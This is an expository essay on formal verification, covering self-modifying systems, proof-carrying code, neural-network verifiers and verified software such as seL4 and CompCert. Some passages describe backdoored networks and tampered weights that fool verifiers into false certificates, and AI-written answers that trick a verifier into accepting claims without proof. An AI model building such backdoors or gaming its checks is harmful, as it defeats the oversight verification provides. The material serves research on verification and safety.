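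In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is safe if it answers every input. The rewrite rule keeps the program's answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs, so every rewritten program is unsafe. The only difficulty is telling whether the original program was safe, and if we know it was, we know the rewrite makes it unsafe. So the theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next rewrite.

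The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose the rewritten program reads the original's answer to input 0 as a number n. On each input y, it runs forever if program n halts on its own text within y steps, and otherwise answers 0. A program that answers n to every input is safe. Its rewritten version is safe exactly when program n never halts on its own text, and no algorithm can decide that for every n.

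This problem is uniform, meaning it covers all programs and rewrites, so a particular rewrite of a particular program may still have an easy safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the theorem need not apply if the system may only make changes from a small fixed set, though this limits how far it can improve itself.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

A system can reject any change that doesn't come with a proof that it is safe, so it doesn't have to decide whether every possible change is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s, under the name proof-carrying code, to let an operating system run code from strangers. An early application was packet filters, small programs that select network data inside the operating system.

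The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may only read certain parts of memory. Whoever supplies the code also supplies a proof that it follows the policy. The operating system computes from the code what needs to be proved, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it. If someone has altered the code, either the check fails or the altered code still follows the policy. Finding the proof is difficult, but the supplier does that, and the operating system only has to check it.

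A self-modifying system can use the same method if the checker always stays in place. "The checker has accepted a safety proof for the current version" is then an inductive invariant. If the checker's axioms are true and the checker works correctly, every version is safe. The system never has to prove that its own axioms are sound, because people have already accepted them as part of the trusted base.

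This also lets the token controllers avoid the Löbian obstacle. A only has to prove that B will send no command without an accepted proof, which is an ordinary claim about B's code. It doesn't have to prove that all of B's commands will be safe. A can also approve a faster checker by proving that it accepts nothing the old one would reject. But A can't use this method to approve a checker with stronger axioms, so the agents can't extend the logic their safety depends on.

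Gumbau Mezquita objects that rechecking after each change gives no general guarantee of correctness. The objection applies to an algorithm that has to give the right answer for every change. A proof checker has an easier task, since it only needs to recognise valid proofs. It can reject a change without determining whether the change is safe.

As a result, it will reject some safe changes. Suppose an update runs the token network correctly, but also simulates the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and creates a second token if the machine halts. If ZFC is consistent, the update is safe, but ZFC cannot prove this, so a checker that relies on ZFC will reject it. Nobody would write such an update on purpose, and in practice the checker would more often reject a safe update because nobody has found a proof or the proof is too long to check. The system also has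 to keep the old version running, or pause, until the check is complete. Otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, it runs an unverified version in the meantime.

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change would be an improvement. Part of its program searches for these proofs while the machine works, using axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, the known properties of its environment, and the utility it is meant to maximise. A change counts as an improvement if making it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

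Schmidhuber showed that every such rewrite is the best choice in this sense, provided the axioms are correct. The machine will miss improvements it can't prove. The Löbian obstacle may be one reason it can't prove them, because the value of a new version can depend on changes that version will later make based on its own proofs. A provable improvement may still be harmful if the utility leaves out something people care about.

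Recent self-improving programs select their changes by testing rather than by proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and keep exploring from the versions that do best on programming benchmarks. They found that a version's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, and proposed a measure based on the descendants. Neither measure proves that a new version is safe.

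## What can be proved about a neural network?

Coding agents that edit their own code get their ideas from a language model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, called weights or parameters, come from training. It turns one list of numbers into another in a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

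After training, a network's weights no longer change, and every run takes a fixed number of operations. A computer stores each input in a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers, so with 32 bits per number it has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 10^48. Running the network on all of them would settle any question about its outputs, so these questions are decidable, and the halting problem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem don't apply. However, nobody can carry out 10^48 runs.

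Most verifiers treat the inputs as real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Verification is still decidable for ReLU networks. Once we fix which neurons receive a positive sum, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check it on the inputs that produce this pattern. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are at most 2^300 patterns to check. Language models also use the exponential function. Alfred Tarski's question of whether an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with exponentiation is still open. But a language model that runs on a computer and accepts texts up to a fixed length is a finite object.

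A verifier usually checks whether every input in a region D gives an output in a safe set S. For ACAS Xu, D could be a range of distances and speeds, and S the outputs that advise a turn. For an image classifier, D often contains all images that differ from a given photo by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs that assign the photo's class. Researchers call this property local robustness. A verifier answers true, false or unknown. "Sound" and "complete" mean the same for verifiers as for proof systems.

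### Turning a formula into a network

Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier *Reluplex* (2017), proved that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete. Their proof constructs a network that has such an input exactly when a given propositional formula has a solution.

Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each condition in the formula, such as "a or not b or c", add the neuron

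ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. To deal with values in between, add two more neurons for each variable and combine them as

ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − ½).

This term is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y be the sum of all these terms. y is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs form a solution of the formula. The claim "y is always positive" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast verifier for all such networks would give a fast way to decide whether any propositional formula has a solution.

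The earlier timetable problem for eleven processes and ten slots becomes a network with 110 inputs and 781 neurons, and the claim that y is always positive amounts to the pigeonhole principle.

The problem is in NP because a violation has a short certificate, the list of neurons that receive a positive sum. Given this list, linear programming quickly finds a violating input. A true claim, like an unsatisfiable formula, may have no short certificate. Reachability for circuits is PSPACE-complete, which makes circuits harder in the worst case. A circuit can run for exponentially many steps, while the networks considered here process each input in a single pass.

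### Verifying a network by hand

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so the claim that y ≤ 1.5 is true for every x between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation, the general method that needs the least computation, computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound doesn't prove the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because y = 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The method doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

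We can recover the connection by splitting the region at x = 0:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | at most 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | at most 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | at most 1 |

The two halves cover all inputs, and y ≤ 1 in both, so the claim is proved. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for the whole region, and if they are too loose, it splits the region and repeats this on each part. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron is active or inactive. It can also find counterexamples if it tests concrete inputs. For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons must end because there are finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons, and linear programming gives an exact answer for each. The number of parts can double with every split, so a complete verifier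 may need exponential time, while one round of bound propagation takes little longer than running the network.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without splitting. Linear bound propagation works this way in every layer, and the strongest current verifiers combine it with branch and bound.

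Linear bounds are not enough for the network built from a formula. If every input is ½, each condition with three alternatives counts as satisfied, and the linear lower bound for the terms meant to exclude ½ is 0, so the verifier can't rule out y = 0 without splitting the input range. In the half where a ≤ ½, the extra term for a equals a, so only a = 0 remains possible. Each split fixes one variable, and 100 variables could require 2^100 parts.

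Reluplex combines splitting with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent with each other and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits on a neuron only when necessary, and often no split is needed.

Lipschitz certification, a faster method than linear bounds, computes a single number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. Multiplying the largest stretching factor of each layer gives one such L. In the example, both layers have the factor √2, so L = 2. Since y = 0 at x = 0, y ≤ 2 for all x between −1 and 1, the same loose bound as with intervals.

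Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no choice of weights can fully avoid the weakness of interval analysis. For any network that classifies three points, there is a true specification about these points that interval analysis cannot prove. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, at distance 2 from each other, for which interval analysis cannot prove of any such network that it classifies the neighbourhoods of radius α around the points correctly. The neighbourhoods don't overlap, and the number of points needed grows only in proportion to 1/α. These theorems concern a single pass of interval analysis, so they don't limit methods that split the region or use tighter bounds.

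### What current verifiers can settle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how many claims about neural networks these methods can settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools competed in the main track on 3,373 claims about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor, settled 3,164 claims (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

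The following table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Claim | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ten properties of the turn advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to an image don't change its class | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
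| VGG-16 | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to an image don't change its class | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The overall 94% depends on which claims the organisers included. Almost a third came from safeNLP, and without it the share falls to 91%. But the designers of several image benchmarks had removed claims that a simple method could prove, so the tools would do better on an unfiltered set.

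One benchmark in the competition consisted of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, converted into ReLU networks much as described above. Four tools solved all of them. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, but random formulas of this size are far from the worst case.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a standard attack to look for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which it returned no results.

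Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list state-of-the-art results for such training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, the best listed network classified about 58% of the unchanged test images correctly. The highest share that a verifier could certify as both correct and robust was 35%. For changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 84% of the unchanged images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66%.

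### How far this is from language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a better comparison, because language models are transformers too, and Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two. Transformers have attention layers, which multiply numbers that all depend on the input, and this makes tight bounds harder to compute. The vision transformer benchmark uses shallow, narrow models to make verification possible, and both models classify only about 60% of the test images correctly.

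The difficulty of proving something about a network depends on the method and the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) notes that recent work has applied Lipschitz certification to models with billions of parameters. The check takes milliseconds per input, but it can certify an input only if the highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than L · ε, and L is often a large overestimate.

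*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to language models in current use. It studies GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or word fragments. The method tries to certify that the model will still predict the same next token after small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside it. Computing exact slopes for all 50,257 outputs would take too long, so the method approximates them and multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, tests found no false certificate in 450 cases, 150 of them for GPT-2. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered the share of cases certified for changes within a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

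This is not a strict proof, since the safety factor comes from testing. The region is also hard to relate to actual prompts. A user can only replace whole tokens, and a neighbourhood of radius 0.002 may not contain the numbers for any other token, in which case the certificate covers only the original text.

Other work looks for better approximations, including *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes using automata theory, which can show what transformers of a certain design are able to compute. Guaranteeing what one trained model does would still require analysing its weights.

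### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Nearly all verifiers prove claims about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. For example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to one million and then subtracting one million gives 0 instead of 0.02.

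Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate a certificate. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used MIPVerify to find the nearby image on which the network was least confident, and made tiny random changes to that image until rounding error changed the network's classification. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and found pairs of nearby images with different classifications that MIPVerify had certified could not exist.

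Murray asked whether the same can happen with a certifier that leaves a wide safety margin. He tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. He found false certificates for each of three normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii that researchers normally use, an extensive search found none for any test image.

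Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier to add a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the same contribution in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences between them. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but for 24 certified images Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, almost 8% of the total. On these tests, the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic matters little for networks that nobody has tampered with, but a certificate can't protect a user who receives the weights from an untrusted source.

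Murray accounts for rounding by calculating how far it can move the outputs anywhere in the region and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. The new certifier rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the CIFAR-10 model. He proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct, so it is part of the trusted base.

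The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. With 64 bits, both give 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build networks that detect the computing environment they are running in. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers the researchers tested missed this backdoor. Hardware can also change the order of additions from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound under these conditions. They expect a sound one to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

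### When the verifier itself is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Some of these failures did not affect safety. Agate, the tool with the most failures, had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

False proofs are more dangerous and harder to notice, because usually nobody knows the right answer. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The tool α,β-CROWN answered 59 of its 60 questions correctly and one incorrectly, while NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and eight incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues count false proofs and invalid counterexamples together, so the number of incorrect answers is only an upper limit on the number of false proofs.

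Without planted counterexamples, a benchmark can make a tool that reports false proofs look successful. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims about vision transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed nearly all claims with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

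Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to lie exactly within the region. If the output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that found a proof.

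A verifier could instead write down its proof for a small independent program to check. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for this in 2022. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the proof would list the split at x = 0 and, for each half, the inequalities that together contradict y > 1.5. The checker only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that the halves cover the region and that the inequalities do contradict y > 1.5. Such checks are becoming more important because AI models have started writing verifiers. Vibecheck's developers had an AI model write its code over two months, and it was the runner-up in 2026, with no incorrect results in the main track.

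Such proofs can be very long, because the verifier splits the region into parts and the proof needs an entry for each one. They also establish the claim only for real arithmetic, unless the inequalities account for rounding. The hardware model checking contest already requires certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

### What a local robustness certificate leaves out

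A local robustness certificate guarantees that a network gives the same answer for all inputs within a certain distance of a particular input. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since a network that labels every image "cat" would satisfy this guarantee for every input.

It also doesn't cover changes that look small to people but alter many pixels, such as a shadow or a slight rotation. Verifiers can handle some of these if the designers describe them mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark involves movements of a robot's camera, but they are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

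The safeNLP benchmark shows how much a proof about a region can leave out. Its networks classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated several rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in this box, including many that correspond to no sentence. But it covers a new rewording only if the language model places it inside the box, and it proves nothing about the language model itself. Even within the boxes, 662 of the 1,080 claims were false.

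A high share of certified test images doesn't guarantee anything about the next image. With a fast method such as Lipschitz certification, a system could check each new input as it arrives and reject those it can't certify. Certifying all inputs in advance is impossible for any classifier that gives more than one answer, because the classification changes somewhere between two inputs with different answers, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A definition of global robustness therefore has to make exceptions, for example where the two highest scores are almost equal. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops a method for verifying global robustness.

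For small control systems, a proof can cover every state in a bounded range. In the cersyve benchmark, a network describes a set of states for a controlled system. The verifier has to show that the set contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves it, so the network serves as an inductive invariant. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve claims and refuted the other six. Each state in these tasks consists of only two to six numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

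## What have finished proofs of software guaranteed?

Ordinary programs are easier to reason about than trained networks because people build them from parts with a known purpose. Some proofs cover programs with thousands of lines of code. A few of these programs have been in use long enough to compare what the proofs guaranteed with the faults people later found.

### A verified operating system kernel

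seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps other programs apart. On 29 July 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, about 27 for each verified line.

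The whole project took about 25 person-years. Designing and programming the kernel took about two, and the proof took about 20. But almost half of the proof work went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse.

The proof uses a method called refinement, which connects a program to a simpler description of what it should do. Suppose the simpler description of the token system has one variable, holder, which names a process. The program stores one bit for each process. The program matches the description if, for every process p, the bit for p is 1 exactly when holder = p. To pass the token from a to b, the program clears a's bit and sets b's, while the description changes holder from a to b. If they matched before the step, they still match afterwards. Two bits can therefore never be 1 at once, because holder has only one value.

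The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification and a more detailed design, then proved that the design refines the specification and that the C code refines the design. The proofs required more than 150 invariants, which accounted for about 80% of the work in the first proof.

The first stage led to about 500 changes in the specification and the design, roughly half of them because of bugs. Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The proof found another 144.

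The team also proved that every call to the kernel eventually returns. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the proof concerns one program that people designed to be understandable.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs about seL4's binary code, access control and information flow. These proofs establish that the kernel stops an application from changing data or learning information without permission, as long as the permissions are set up correctly. Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs.

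The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly.
- The logic is consistent and the proof checker has accepted only a correct proof.

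The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something about a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the binary code matches the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. This is the project's own count, but the code and proofs have been open to outsiders since 2014. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler.

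A 2026 audit fits this pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0 fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code outside the scope of the proofs. Some of the fixes affected security. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of the problems.

### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

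Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. It avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

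CompCert mistranslated this expression, among others:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should evaluate to 1, but CompCert produced 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which processes the source code before the verified part runs.

Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model didn't include this limit. The proof was correct for the modeled processor, but CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the real one. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

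Most optimisation happens in the middle stages of a compiler. The researchers found bugs there in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find a wrong translation. Random tests can't show that no bugs remain, but the same tests had found hundreds in the other compilers. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the rules the front end had got wrong.

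*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* reports that Regehr, one of the researchers, later tested CompCert again and that random testing found no bugs in the latest versions he checked. The essay also notes that CompCert's developers wrote it in Coq and used an unverified program to turn it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Users therefore have to trust that program, the OCaml compiler, their operating system and their processor.

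### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The Ivy proofs of Paxos concern the protocol's design, but other projects have verified programs that implement such protocols. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three of these programs, all research prototypes. IronFleet uses a version of Paxos, Verdi uses a similar protocol called Raft, and Chapar stores data on several servers with a weaker guarantee about the order of updates. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months.

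| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in several pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The bug in IronFleet's build tool was especially dangerous because the prover included with IronFleet crashed due to incompatible libraries, and the tool then reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted a contradiction.

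IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the program still passed verification. A customer's payment could then go through twice if the network duplicated the message. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they didn't understand the guarantee to include this requirement.

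One of the 11 bugs in the first row involved code generated from a verified function. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory for unfinished calls and crashed. Coq's logic has no such memory limit, so the function's proof did not rule out the crash.

For comparison, the researchers read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But protocols are known to be hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

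### What a proof leaves in the trusted base

Together, these cases show what users of a verified program still have to trust:

| Part of the trusted base | What went wrong, or could |
|---|---|
| The specification includes everything users need | IronFleet could carry out a request twice |
| The model of the language and processor is accurate | CompCert produced a number too large for the instruction |
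| Unverified code does what the proof expects | Verdi misread partial requests |
| Memory and other resources are sufficient | A verified function exhausted its memory |
| Translation into machine code preserves meaning | A C compiler could add a bug to verified source code |
| The checker and the scripts around it work | IronFleet's build tool accepted false claims |
| The axioms are consistent | An inconsistent system could prove anything |
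| The hardware works | A cosmic ray could change a bit in memory |

Many of these assumptions can be tested. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty code at the edge of the verified part was typically only a few hundred lines long. Their tests for this code and for the verification tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Developers can also replace an assumption with a proof, as the seL4 team did for the compiler. The seL4 Foundation expects that proofs could in principle eventually cover all the remaining software on its list, but assumptions about the physical machine will always remain.

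### Do proofs need human readers?

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would fail because its proofs lack the social checking that makes mathematics reliable. Mathematicians read a new proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, which often exposes mistakes. The three argued that a proof about a program is so long, tedious and uninteresting to others that hardly anyone would read it, which leaves little reason to believe it.

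The seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, too many for anyone on the team to keep in mind or check reliably by hand. Isabelle, the proof checker, checks every step, so people only have to trust Isabelle. Many projects use it, so its users have far more reason to examine it than any single proof. Only a small part of Isabelle decides whether a proof is valid, and a separate program can check its proofs again.

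Experience with seL4 and CompCert supports this reply. In both, people found faults around the verified code but none in the properties the machine had checked. Lipton's own blog discussed CompCert in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

The critics' other objections have held up better. According to Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, they also argued that specifications are unreliable, that real systems are too messy to specify, and that reliability requires more than verification. Fonseca and colleagues' results support the first and last objections. The social process is still necessary for specifications, because people have to read them and agree that they describe what they want.

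The labor required was another obstacle. CompCert's first correctness proof took six person-years, and seL4's took 20. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), Huang, Ebersold and colleagues noted considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

### How AI changes the cost

Language models can now write programs together with their proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it. This makes verification unusually suitable for AI if the specification is right.

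*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often language models could supply a program and a proof. One task was to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. If the verifier rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total.

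The tasks used Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof work to an SMT solver, while in Lean the author usually has to supply more of the proof. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. No single model did as well. In Verus, the best was GPT-5 with 31%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

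Models do better when they only have to prove an existing program correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs without their proof annotations. Claude 3 Opus completed 68% of them when the benchmark appeared. Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% about a year later.

Results in Lean have also improved, but they depend heavily on the test and the tools around the model:

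- In *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% of 189 small programming tasks when it had only the specification and Lean's tools. With a method that plans the program and the proof together, it solved 72%.
- *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a specialised prover completed 54% of the correctness proofs on another set of small tasks, for programs that people had already checked. General reasoning models managed at most 24%.

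The strongest models of October 2026 are newer than the ones in these tests, so the figures probably understate what is possible now.

Success on single functions doesn't guarantee success on whole projects. *Vero* (2026) tests coding agents on software repositories and counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every requirement. An agent could prove a high share of the requirements because most were easy, and its program might violate the one it didn't prove.

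### Programs that satisfy the wrong specification

A model that searches for any program meeting a specification will also find programs that the specification's author didn't want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

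Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions in a random sample. Some had lost a requirement when a language model translated them from another language, and others had been incomplete from the start. The researchers also had to guard against translations that replaced a difficult requirement with "true" and answers that used commands to make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

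A specification can be correct and still leave out something important. *P³* reports that agents sometimes solved tasks with exponential-time algorithms because the specifications didn't limit running time. The proofs guaranteed correct answers, but on large inputs the programs might take longer than a human lifetime to produce them.

### Larger projects

Large verification projects still depend on specialists. In 2026, after years of work, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the functional correctness proof for a version of seL4 that runs time-critical and less critical programs on the same RISC-V processor. Aktagon describes more recent efforts that benefit from AI, including Igor Konnov's safety proof in Lean for Ben-Or, a protocol that lets computers reach agreement. Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify a major application from end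 to end.

Mathematics gives a better idea of how many proofs AI can produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a reader can leave the proof to Lean and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. These theorems don't show that the model could verify a large program, whose specification people may still have to work out.

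### What better proof search cannot change

An AI system can find some proofs much sooner than a machine that tries every possible text. But it can't make more statements provable, because the axioms and rules alone determine which proofs the checker accepts. If ZFC is consistent, no AI system can find a proof in ZFC that the 215-state machine runs forever.

An AI system could propose a stronger axiom from which the missing statement follows. People would then have to decide whether to add the axiom to the trusted base. The limit also applies to an AI system that labels statements true without giving proofs. Such a system is an algorithm, so if it accepts only finitely valid sentences, it must miss some of them.

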